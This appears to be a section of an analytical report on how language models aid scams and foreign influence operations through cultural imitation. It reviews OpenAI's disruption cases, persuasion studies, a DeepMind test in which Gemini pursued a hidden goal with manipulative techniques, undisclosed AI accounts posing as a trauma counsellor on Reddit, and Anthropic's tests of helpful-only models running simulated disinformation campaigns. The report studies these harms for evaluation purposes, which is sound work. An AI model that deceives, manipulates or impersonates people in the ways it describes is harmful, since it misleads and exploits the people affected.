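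Fortune (2026) found that one listed author did not know the site was using her name and that two of the experts had died before the institute existed. The institute says it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI also found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but could not determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

Other operators did have ChatGPT write at length. One user, probably in Russia, generated articles for African news sites that praised Russia and criticised Ukraine and the West. Many appeared under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a PhD from the University of Bergen in Norway. OpenAI found the byline on 53 articles but no good evidence that Godsin exists. The user asked for the style of a human journalist, and sometimes for text without the long dashes that readers associate with AI. In an article on a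 Ghanaian site, somebody had deleted the dashes and left a garbled sentence.

An Iranian operation is the clearest case for the value of fluent imitation. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* exposed a group that had invented seven journalists to write about the war between the United States and Iran. Most had biographies that listed America as home, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The operators prompted ChatGPT mainly in Persian, using it to improve long articles and write pitches to editors. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that about a dozen outlets published nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, including one outlet with almost two million Facebook followers.

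Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that the model helped the Iranians write English that seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. A similar group would have found this much harder a few years ago, he said. He is probably right, but the editors may not have been very strict judges. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that one of the outlets, Daily Kos, published its share of the articles in a community section where anyone can post without prior review. The Middle East Monitor, a British site, ran at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Its editors had to decide that the articles were worth publishing, but they may never have considered whether the authors sounded American.

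### Hiring the insiders

The same OpenAI report describes a Russian operation in Latin America that recruited locals so that it didn't have to imitate their culture. Its front was the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in the region. The centre's head, "Mia Clark", was an invented person. Its employees in Latin America were real, and they produced most of its published work in good faith.

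The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write progress reports for their superiors. A small part of the work was creating fake leaked documents and scripts for fake audio recordings. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes two of the recordings. In one, the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador seemed to insult Ecuadorians. In the other, a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company said that the government was about to cut off the water to La Paz, which the government denied. The second recording relied on cultural imitation because the speaker had to sound Bolivian to Bolivians, but nothing published about the case shows how much of that imitation came from the script and how much from the voice.

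The operators also claimed to have posed as a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. At least one event took place. After a Polish news site reported it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. The schools had little reason to scrutinise the style of a message that seemed to come from their education authority.

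### What gave the operators away

The best-known slip is on the Burke Institute's website, where an article about Germany mentions "the Svetofor coalition". Germans called their government of Social Democrats, Liberals and Greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light". Few people who think in German or English would use the word. OpenAI concludes that somebody wrote the article in a Slavic language and machine-translated it.

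ChatGPT did not write that article, although the operators were then using it for social media posts and could presumably have had it check their website too. A Telegram channel linked to the same operators posed as an American outlet and promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". People with access to a competent model evidently do not always use it where they need it.

The table sorts the clues in these cases by whether a more competent model would have removed them.

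| Clue | Where it appeared | Would a better model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| "The Svetofor coalition" | Burke Institute website | Yes |
| "Unhackneyed perspective on hazzy" | Supposedly American Telegram channel | Yes |
| Unnatural Japanese hashtag | Chinese campaign against Japan's prime minister | Yes |
| Supervision by the International Criminal Court | Fake lawyers' messages | Only if the scammers let it correct their story |
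| Korean account name on a comment in Urdu | Chinese network on TikTok | Only if it also managed the accounts |
| No law licence, street addresses that don't seem to exist | Fake law firms | No |
| No trace in Norwegian research records | "Dr Manuel Godsin" | No |
| Experts who died before the institute existed | Burke Institute website | No |
| Page managers in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan | Supposedly Argentine news pages | No |

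The first three are language errors, and they are already disappearing. Within weeks, the Chinese operators replaced their hashtag, which meant "right-wing symbiont", with a more natural version, apparently without ChatGPT's help. Anyone who relies on odd phrasing to spot foreign operators will catch fewer as models improve and operators use the models more thoroughly.

The clues in the last four rows come from records that the impostor does not control. An impostor can use a model to forge a bar association card, but not to add a name to the state's register of attorneys. These records only help if somebody checks them. Godsin's doctorate was as easy to check before the first article as after the fifty-third. Iran Journal reports that one of the Iranians' invented journalists, "Michael Harrison", had already been exposed in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. The group was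 still getting articles published in October.

Other clues were visible only to OpenAI. The operators of one set of accounts posed as a Hong Kong consulting firm and wrote emails offering American officials and policy analysts well-paid advisory work. They wrote their prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland, whereas Hong Kong normally uses traditional ones. If the emails were sent, the recipients saw only the English text. The operators could have hidden the prompts from OpenAI by running a model on their own computers, but not by improving their English.

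### What decided how far a message travelled

In another case, a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. A tweet from an account with more than 600,000 followers got over 150,000 views, while one from an account with 827 followers got 57. Since the tweets came from the same model and prompt, differences in the writing are unlikely to explain a more than 2,600-fold difference in views. OpenAI concludes that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than the use of AI. It similarly regards targeted adverts as a key driver of engagement in "Date Bait".

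This is good evidence that a convincing tweet fails without an audience, but weaker evidence that convincing writing doesn't matter, because nobody posted a clumsy tweet from the large account for comparison.

A case from the Philippines offers a little evidence on that question. OpenAI connected it to a local marketing company, which used ChatGPT to write comments supporting President Marcos in English and in Taglish, a mixture of Tagalog and English. A Philippine company presumably knows how Filipinos talk about politics and could have rejected anything that sounded wrong. Even so, none of the comments OpenAI found got more than nine replies, likes or shares, and most got none. The Chinese operators' improved hashtag didn't attract viewers either. They posted the same video under an English title, the old hashtag and the new one, and no version had more than four views when OpenAI checked.

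OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 operations stay on one platform, category 3 operations reach several communities on several platforms, and category 4 operations reach mainstream media.

| Operators posed as | What ChatGPT mainly supplied | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Americans and Chinese immigrants (China) | Comments and images | 1 |
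| Ordinary Filipinos (Philippines) | Comments | 2 |
| Burke Institute scholars (Russia) | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| Unconnected social media users (Rybar, Russia) | Batches of comments | High 3 |
| Argentine news outlets and their readers (several countries) | Articles and comments | Low 4 |
| A scholar with a Norwegian doctorate (Russia) | Articles and posts | Low 4 |
| Journalists, mostly American (Iran) | Edited articles and pitches | 4 |
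| A Latin American research centre (Russia) | Internal reports, some forgeries | 5 |

Operations that used ChatGPT for more cultural imitation did not get higher ratings. The highest-rated operation used it mostly for paperwork, while the lowest-rated one used it to write as Americans. This is partly because an operation earns a 4 on the scale by getting into the media. But OpenAI's October investigation also found, according to NPR, that false stories placed in established outlets appeared to reach more people than campaigns that relied on fake accounts.

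Imitation is probably most useful when one person controls access, such as an editor who can publish an article or an interviewer who can offer a job. Convincing that person once can achieve more than posting thousands of comments. The Iranian group's comments attracted little attention, but its articles reached the readers of real publications.

### What the record leaves out

OpenAI can see only how people use its own models. When a user connected with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign against Japan's prime minister, ChatGPT refused, but the campaign seems to have gone ahead anyway. The same user's reports described teams running Chinese models on their own machines, where no developer can monitor their use. The user who wrote as Godsin also used Google's Gemini. DiResta (2026) writes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that Iranian state propagandists have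 used Anthropic's Claude to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* argues that AI companies should routinely report such activity, as social media companies already do.

Much of what the public knows about results comes from the operators, who have reasons to exaggerate to their bosses. The Russians in Latin America took credit for some events they had not caused. The Chinese user claimed that colleagues had posed as American immigration officials to frighten a dissident in the United States, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The user also recorded that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms and that fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments. That figure is perhaps more believable because it is less flattering.

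Views and shares do not show whether anyone changed their mind. DiResta writes that it remains in question whether foreign influence campaigns in general change people's minds. Settling that question takes controlled experiments rather than case reports.

The cases are also a biased sample, because careless operators are easier to catch. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* says that a meaningful share of the activity it investigates falls into a grey zone, where a request such as a translation could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. The Cambodian scammers revealed their intent by having ChatGPT write daily reports on their targets, and a few gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking for tax advice. Someone who used ChatGPT only to make a letter sound like an American lawyer's might never appear in these reports.

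## How much does convincing cultural imitation add to the harm?

OpenAI's case reports describe what scammers and propagandists did with a model, but not what they would have achieved without one. Measuring what a model adds requires a comparison, and the result depends heavily on the baseline.

### Counting the extra victims

Written as a difference, uplift is

uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without it.

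Subtracting the rates, instead of dividing them as Vaccaro and colleagues do, converts directly into victims. Marginal risk uses a different baseline:

marginal risk = success rate with the new model − success rate with the best existing alternative.

Suppose a gang makes 10,000 scam attempts. One existing alternative is an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run. All the figures in this table are invented.

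| What the gang uses | Success rate | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 1.0% | 100 |
| Existing open-weight model | 1.15% | 115 |
| New model | 1.2% | 120 |

The new model's uplift is 20 victims, but its marginal risk is 5. Keeping the new model private would prevent at most those 5, because nobody can recall the open-weight model.

Marginal risk can understate the total harm because the baseline rises with each release. If four releases in a row each add 5 victims, every developer can truthfully call their own contribution small, but the gang ends up with 20 more victims than before the first release. An evaluator should therefore report both the increase from the latest release and the total increase across all releases.

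Both also assume that the gang makes the same number of attempts with or without the model. If a model saves enough labour for the gang to make 20,000 attempts, the gang gets 200 victims at the old success rate of 1.0%, which is 100 more than before. More persuasive messages would add another 40. OpenAI mostly caught people using ChatGPT for translation and bulk writing, so the extra volume could easily matter more than the extra persuasiveness.

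Better imitation can raise the success rate only if it makes more people believe the impostor and if believing makes them more likely to pay. Let p be the share of targets who take the impostor for genuine, h₁ the success rate among those who do, and h₀ the success rate among those who don't. Then

success rate = h₀ + p(h₁ − h₀),

and, if the model changes nothing else, the gain from better imitation is the increase in p multiplied by (h₁ − h₀).

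The invented gang fits this formula if 1.5% of believers and 0.5% of doubters pay, and the new model raises the share of believers from 50% to 70%. The success rate then rises from 1.0% to 1.2%. But if the gang targets frightened pensioners, 90% of whom already believe its unaided messages, even a perfect imitation could convince only the remaining 10%, adding at most 10 victims per 10,000 attempts. If the speaker's identity doesn't affect whether people pay, h₁ equals h₀ and imitation adds nothing.

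No experiment has measured both parts of this product for cultural imitation. Several have measured something close to one of them.

### Emails that mention a colleague

Phishing emails try to trick people into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) tested in *Engineered Persuasion* whether these emails become more convincing as they include more about the recipient's work. They asked 180 working Americans for details of their jobs and had GPT-4o write eight emails to each person, two at each of four levels of detail. Participants rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. Four emails failed to generate, leaving 1,436 ratings.

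| Level | What the model knew | Average rating (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Employer | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| 2 | Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| 3 | Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| 4 | Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

After adjustment, ratings were 7.6 points higher at the highest level than at the lowest, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.1 to 11.1. That is about a quarter of a standard deviation, so individual ratings varied far more than the averages did. For opening the link, only Level 4 differed clearly from Level 1.

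Francia and colleagues report that Level 4 multiplied the odds of choosing to open the link by 2.29, whereas the percentages in the table give a factor of 1.61. Both are correct. The larger figure estimates the change for a particular person, and the smaller one gives the change across the whole group. The estimate for one person comes out larger when people differ a lot in how trusting they are to begin with. An employer estimating how many staff would click should use the smaller figure.

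Detail also made people less likely to report the email. Among those who wouldn't open the link, the share who would report it fell from 37% at Level 1 to 28% at Level 4, while more chose just to delete it. As a share of all emails, reports fell from about 25% to 16%. This could matter as much as the clicks, since one report can protect everyone else in the company.

More information did not make every email more convincing. At Level 4, 300 emails came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants would have opened the link in 47.3% of them. The published totals imply a rate of only about 21% for the other 58 emails at that level, lower than for emails that mentioned only the employer. The sender may not explain the difference, because GPT-4o chose the senders itself and 58 emails is a small sample. Still, GPT-4o had the same information for all 358 emails and evidently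 used it much better in some than in others.

The participants' explanations suggest why. They mentioned the fit between the email and their work 329 times, and in a third of those mentions it made the email less convincing. One email asked for lesson plans from someone who didn't write them. The effect of tone also depended on the workplace. A casual email convinced someone whose office was casual, while another participant found a greeting "way too white collar" for the people they dealt with. Of 62 comments on the use of email, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have phoned or used the company's chat software.

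These are failures of professional imitation, and a model with more knowledge of an occupation might avoid some of them. But the customs of a particular office are harder to learn than those of an occupation. The details that helped most, a coworker's name and a current project, came from the participants themselves. A real attacker would have to find out such details even with a model that scored perfectly on every cultural benchmark.

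Participants knew that every message was a simulated phishing email, so the 43% doesn't estimate how many people would click at work, where some would be in a hurry and others would never open the message. Comparing the four levels is safer because everyone rated them all under the same conditions, but the gap between them might be wider or narrower in a real inbox. The study measures how much information helps GPT-4o write these emails. It included no emails written without a model, so it can't show how much GPT-4o helps an attacker.

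### The trauma counsellor on Reddit

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its users, so participants were not forewarned. Olejnik later took discussion threads from the same forum. Users award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind, which gives researchers a measure of persuasion.

The accounts took on whatever identities suited the discussion. One posed as a trauma counsellor, another as a rape survivor, and another as a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes three kinds of reply, which the researchers assigned to posts at random. Generic replies used only the post. For personalised replies, another model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier comments.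 Community-aligned replies came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas.

| Reply | Share that won a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% |
| Generic | 17% |
| Community-aligned | 9% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% |

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and objected that users had never agreed to take part. The accounts had also broken a rule against undisclosed AI comments. People had discussed painful personal subjects with what they took to be a fellow survivor or a professional, and the researchers had analysed their posting histories to work out who they were. The researchers had also told the model in its prompts that users had given informed consent. They replied that they had checked every comment by hand before posting it and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university issued a formal warning to the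 lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

Even without the ethical problems, the experiment couldn't show what the false identities contributed. It randomised how the model produced a reply, but not whether the reply claimed an identity. The model presumably claimed to be a trauma counsellor when the post was about trauma, so comparing replies with and without such claims would also mean comparing different subjects and posters. Replies with false identities also contained fluent, well-organised arguments, which might have won the delta anyway. Isolating the effect of the identity would require two versions of the same reply, one with the words "as a trauma counsellor" and one without.

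The comparison with human commenters is weaker still, because nobody assigned people to posts at random and many human comments are quick remarks by people not trying very hard to persuade anyone. The sixfold advantage is over the forum's usual comments, and a determined human impostor would probably have done better than 3%.

The comparison among the AI replies is more informative, and it gives little support to the idea that sounding like an insider is what persuades people. The model trained on the community's own successful comments received about half as many deltas as the generic model. Training may have weakened its arguments while improving its style, so the result doesn't prove that fitting in is no help. But if fitting in were the main source of persuasion, the trained model would probably have received more deltas than the generic one.

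### Persuasion without a persona

A model can change people's minds even when it is openly a chatbot. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), published by Google DeepMind in March 2026, reports an experiment with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants made a decision about a public policy, a hypothetical investment or which of two invented health supplements to choose. About a third read cards with one-sided information. The others chatted with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one option. In half of those conversations, the model also had instructions to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

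The table gives the share of participants who switched sides, out of those who had at first leaned away from the option being promoted.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

Compared with the cards, the model told to manipulate had odds ratios of 2.10 for policy, 3.44 for investment and 1.42 for health. The investment figure corresponds to an uplift of up to 30 percentage points. The uplift was smaller when participants had to give something up. About 62% staked a bonus on their chosen investment after talking to the manipulative model, against 52% after reading the cards. In the policy task, 15% gave part of their bonus to a campaign group (also invented), against 12%, a difference that could be due to chance.

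The health result depends partly on the cards, which were unusually persuasive in that task. The health cards were reviews by members of a focus group, while the investment cards gave analysts' views and the policy cards summarised opinions from web searches. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the reviews may have appealed more to participants. If so, testimony from apparently ordinary people can persuade even as a few lines of static text, which would be mild evidence that a claimed identity helps. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure, and participants also rated the model as less helpful and more repetitive about health.

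More manipulation did not reliably bring more success. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3% of its messages when told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal, but none of the four outcomes in that task differed significantly between these conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less persuasion, while blaming an outside group and casting doubt on other sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the model may have resorted to fear when a participant was already resisting. The counts are also rough, because the model that counted the techniques was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on difficult ones.

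An evaluator who counts manipulative phrases could therefore misjudge how dangerous a model is, much as one who counts cultural markers could misjudge how convincing an imitation is.

Results also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on health and policy, such as agreeing to see an adviser or giving up part of a bonus, but their existing beliefs strengthened less often. British and American participants were more alike, though Americans more often donated and strengthened their views on policy.

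This comparison doesn't show that models manipulate people in some countries more effectively than in others. It pools the conditions, apparently including the people who only read cards, and the policies, funds and bonuses differed from country to country. A population that donates more after reading a card may simply be more generous. The relevant figure would be the model's gain over the cards within each country. Akbulut and colleagues are still right to conclude that a test in one country may not predict results in another.

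Participants knew they were talking to an AI system, so the experiment did not test imitation. It did show that a model can have a large effect on stated beliefs without pretending to be anyone.

Evidence on personalisation points the same way. Hackenburg and colleagues found in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025) that tailoring a model's arguments to the individual made only a small difference. Akbulut and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the amount of factual information in the responses mattered more than personalisation or model size. They also cite an earlier study by Matz and colleagues, in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than generic ones. They note that researchers define personalisation in different ways.

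Personalisation adapts a message to the listener, while imitation changes who seems to be speaking. Both are supposed to work by making the message feel more familiar, so the small effect of personalisation is a reason to doubt claims that familiarity alone makes a model much more persuasive. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because a scam that asks a victim to pay a lawyer who doesn't exist depends on a false identity, which accurate facts and good arguments can't replace.

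### Running a whole campaign

All these experiments concern single messages or conversations, whereas an influence operation has to manage many accounts over weeks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test of whether a model could run such an operation by itself. Anthropic used a helpful-only model, a version with reduced refusal training, to measure what the model could do rather than what it would agree to do. The test used simulated social media platforms, where the model had to deal with moderators and opponents.

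In one scenario, a user asked for a fake grassroots campaign to discourage supporters of a political candidate from voting. In the other, the user wanted to inflame social divisions with emotional messages tailored to different cultural groups. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and each model's score is the average share of criteria it met.

| Helpful-only model | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
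|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |

Mythos Preview met about 42 criteria in one scenario and 29 in the other. Anthropic concluded that the model still needed substantial human direction for most steps and could not effectively manage personas and networks of accounts on its own. Outside evaluators reached similar conclusions. With its full training, the model scored close to 0% because it generally refused to begin.

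The scenario about social divisions is the closest this test comes to cultural imitation, and all three models did worse on it. But Anthropic did not publish separate scores for the cultural tailoring, so the worse performance may have come from any of the other steps. No members of the targeted groups judged the messages either.

The table compares models working alone, so it also doesn't measure uplift, or how much a model helps a person. Most of the operators OpenAI has caught were people using a model for part of the job. A model that can't run a campaign by itself may still save a human propagandist half the work. To measure that, Anthropic would have to give the same task to people with and without the model.

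Later system cards have continued the series. On an updated version of the test, Anthropic found that a helpful-only Claude Opus 5 remained well below the level needed to run an autonomous operation, and that the fully trained model still refused. Anthropic ran the test again for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, shows that this card also has a section on malicious influence campaigns. The two are one model with different sets of safeguards. Anthropic changed the test after April, so scores from the newer version can't be compared directly with those in the table. The April scores also don't set a limit on what Fable 5.2 can do, because it is a considerably stronger model.

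### More propaganda and changed opinions

Much of the disagreement about how dangerous these models are comes from confusing success at producing propaganda with success at changing opinion. DiResta notes that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns without necessarily changing public opinion. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used Claude to produce articles in volume. This clearly increased output, but it doesn't show whether any Moldovan thought differently afterwards, and an editor with that background presumably already knew what Moldovans sound like.

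In the invented scam, more production led directly to more victims, because each target decides separately whether to pay. The relationship is less simple for propaganda, because extra comments compete for the same readers. Most of the comments that OpenAI traced reached hardly anyone.

Changing opinions may also be the wrong measure of success. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, Jackson and Hendrix (2026) write that Russian operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. Their article introduces an interview with Linvill and his Clemson colleague Patrick Warren, whose team followed fabricated stories about Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelenskyy through social media and into Google searches. A person who looks up a false story and decides it is nonsense has still spent time on a subject the propagandists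 chose.

If the goal is to draw attention to a false story, imitation probably matters most at the beginning, when the story needs a plausible first source. Once real people are arguing about it, few will check whether the original author sounded Ukrainian or American. A better imitator might therefore start more false stories without making any of them spread further.

In the DeepMind experiment, a short chat moved many people to the other side, but this doesn't settle the question in favour of changed opinions. The participants had agreed to discuss a set topic for at least five exchanges, and propagandists rarely get that much attention. A fraudster who already has a victim in a long private chat does get it, so the finding may be more worrying for fraud than for propaganda.

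### An experiment that would isolate imitation

Researchers could measure what cultural imitation adds by randomly assigning outsiders different tools and having insiders judge the results. In a test of Finnish culture, the outsiders could again be Estonians who speak some Finnish. One group would get a language model, another a translation program and a third no tool. All would answer everyday questions and write ordinary messages while claiming to be Finns. Finnish judges would read these texts one at a time, mixed with texts by real Finns, and say whether each writer was Finnish.

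The difference between the translation group and the group with no help would measure the benefit of language help. The difference between the model group and the translation group would measure what the model adds beyond language, including both cultural knowledge and general writing skill. To help separate these, a fourth group should use the same model with instructions only to translate and correct. Comparing the two model groups comes closest to isolating cultural imitation. Adding a fifth group with an older open-weight model would help estimate the marginal gain.

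The texts by real Finns also matter because they show the highest rate an impostor could reasonably expect. That rate may be well below 100%, as it was for the genuine locals in Gao and colleagues' study.

An experiment of this kind could be fairly small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in belief from 50% to 70%, as in the invented scam, researchers would need about 90 independent judgements per group. Distinguishing the new model's 70% from the open-weight model's 65% would take about 1,400. Measuring victims directly would be impractical, even if someone were willing to run the scams. Detecting the rise from 1.0% to 1.2% would take about 43,000 scam attempts per group, and detecting the difference between 1.15% and 1.2% would take about 730,000.

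The judges' verdicts would give only the change in p. Measuring h₁ − h₀, the difference that belief makes to what people do, needs a separate experiment that sends the same request with and without the claimed identity. Participants in the phishing study knew which messages were the test, and the people on Reddit hadn't agreed to take part. One way to avoid both problems is to recruit volunteers who consent to receive a harmless test message at some unannounced time in the following months. They would probably be a little more suspicious than usual, but much less so than people rating eight fake emails in a row.

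A study of professional imitation could have laypeople pose as lawyers to both practising attorneys and members of the public who resemble the usual victims of fraud. The attorneys' judgments would show how good the imitation is, and the public's would show how much of that quality helps a scammer.

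## What is cultural simulation good for, and can the good be had without the impersonation?

Restricting cultural simulation to hinder impostors would also hinder honest users. The extent depends on whether they need a model that can provide information about a culture, one that serves its members, or one that impersonates a member.

### Answers for the wrong country

A model asked in French when the constitution was signed may reply that the United States Constitution was signed on 17 September 1787. The example comes from Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, who put 44 questions to 32 models in 12 languages. The right answers differ by country, as with the emergency phone number or the end of the tax year, but the questions never name one. In the 11 languages other than English, the American answer appeared in 50% of responses. It would have been correct by coincidence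 26% of the time, because countries share some answers, so the average bias towards the United States was

0.50 − 0.26 = 0.24.

Much of this bias is fairly harmless. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the right local answer and added the American one. In another 8.7%, it preferred an answer that suits the United States and only some of the countries where the language is spoken, such as 911, which works in Mexico but not in Spain. In 6.5%, it gave the American answer instead of the local one.

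Language is also a poor guide to what a migrant needs. A Korean speaker in Chicago who asks for the emergency number in Korean should get 911, but this test would count that answer towards the bias. A tax assistant for migrants therefore has to find out where the user lives and works before it answers.

Users can often get local answers from a model just by saying where they live. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) tested seven models on questions with one local and one American answer. The models usually did at least 10 percentage points better when the question was in English and began "I live in [country]" than when it was in the local language and named no country. The largest gap was 68 points, for one model in Bengali.

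Weak Bengali may explain part of that gap, because the comparison changes both the language and the context. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) separates the two effects by also asking questions unrelated to culture. Across 13 locales and about 80 models, asking in the local language generally gave models better access to local knowledge, but their weaker command of the language often hid this advantage.

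When a user says "I live in Turkey", the statement describes the user, so the model can stay an assistant. CultureConverse and WorldBench reward this kind of help. Giving the model an identity can even make it worse at helping. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *'A Woman is More Culturally Knowledgeable than A Man?'*, gave four models 34 personas and found that the models interpreted social norms more accurately with socially desirable personas, such as a thin person, than with less desirable ones, such as a fat person.

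Naming the country does have a cost. When Veselovsky's team asked for short stories, it made them more alike and more stereotyped. The researchers got better results by changing the model's internal state directly. They averaged its internal state over prompts that produced local answers, subtracted the average over prompts that did not, and added a multiple of the difference, v, while the model was writing:

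new state = old state + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. The resulting stories were less stereotyped and as varied as those written without a named country.

### Patients and witnesses

A medical student can't practise giving bad news to a simulated patient that keeps behaving like a helpful assistant. Medical schools usually hire actors to play patients, but *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills* (Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues, 2025) points out that actors are expensive and can't represent the full social diversity of patients. This is the best argument for simulating patients from many cultures, although the trials below tested simulated patients in general and did not test whether cultural variety helps.

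*Effects of a Generative AI Virtual Patient on Serious Illness Communication Skills* (Haut, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging trial. The researchers randomly assigned 51 clinicians and students to spend 30 minutes either reading about difficult conversations or practising them with a computer-animated woman with incurable lung cancer. Participants then spoke with actors playing patients, and raters scored the conversations without knowing who had received which training. On a scale from 0 to 1, the practice group improved by 0.09 more than the reading group (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.14).

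The practice group also received automated feedback, which may explain much of the benefit. Louie and Yang (2025), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested this with 94 novice counsellors. Those who practised with feedback got better at reflecting clients' feelings back to them and asking questions, while those who only practised did not improve and their empathy declined. Without feedback, practising with even a convincing simulated patient may just let people repeat their mistakes.

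Chatbot patients have also not yet been shown to improve on good ordinary teaching. Wang, Duggal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-Powered Patient Simulator for Communication Skills Training*, added three months of chatbot practice to the normal course for 22 of 50 medical students and found no significant benefit in their exam scores. They also describe a comparison with actors by Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues (2025), in *Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation*, in which 378 students rated their own skills. By those ratings, both methods helped, but the actors did better. The chatbot's main advantage is that students can practice with it repeatedly and at any hour.

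Lawyers have a similar need, because junior attorneys rarely get to practise questioning a difficult witness under oath. Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, built a simulated witness with ten possible temperaments, including combative, nervous and overprepared. Each question changes the witness's stress according to

stress = 0.5 × pressure + 0.3 × sensitivity of the topic + 0.2 if the question is leading.

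With invented scores of 0.6 for pressure and 0.5 for sensitivity, a leading question produces a stress of 0.65. More stress makes the witness less composed, and sustained pressure makes them less cooperative. In a blind comparison, attorneys did not consistently prefer either the simulated testimony or real transcripts. This is evidence that the simulation is realistic, but the researchers rightly treat teaching value as a separate question, and they did not measure whether the attorneys became better at questioning witnesses.

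### Simulated customers

Developers also use models as test users, because hiring people to try every version of a product is slow. Simulated people can help build a better product. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) describes a model for psychiatric interviews that was trained in simulation and then interviewed clinicians playing patients. The clinicians rated its empathy 3.39 out of 5, compared with 2.89 for the untrained version.

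Using simulated customers to predict how well a product will work is riskier. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues asked people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to carry out shopping tasks, such as returning an order, by chatting with a customer-service agent that ran on GPT-4o. They chose 18 tasks, three from each of six difficulty levels, grouped by how often the agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. At each level, they compared how often the agent succeeded with people and with simulated customers. The table gives the average gap for participants aged 18 to 34.

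| Participants | Agent succeeded | Average gap from simulation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| White Americans, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Black Americans, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Indians | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenyans | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigerians | 43.7% | 17.6 |

Some of the gap would probably have appeared even with perfect simulated customers. A task that succeeds 30% of the time will fail five times in a row in about 17% of cases (0.7⁵), so some tasks landed in the hardest group through bad luck and would have gone better on a second try with anyone. The 30.8% success rate that Americans had in that group is therefore not entirely due to a failure of simulation.

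Across all ages, the agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Both groups drew from the same 18 tasks, so the gap can't come from one group happening to get easier tasks. A developer who tested only with simulated customers might never discover it. The choice of simulator also affected the results. Over the full set of 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that played the customer raised the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

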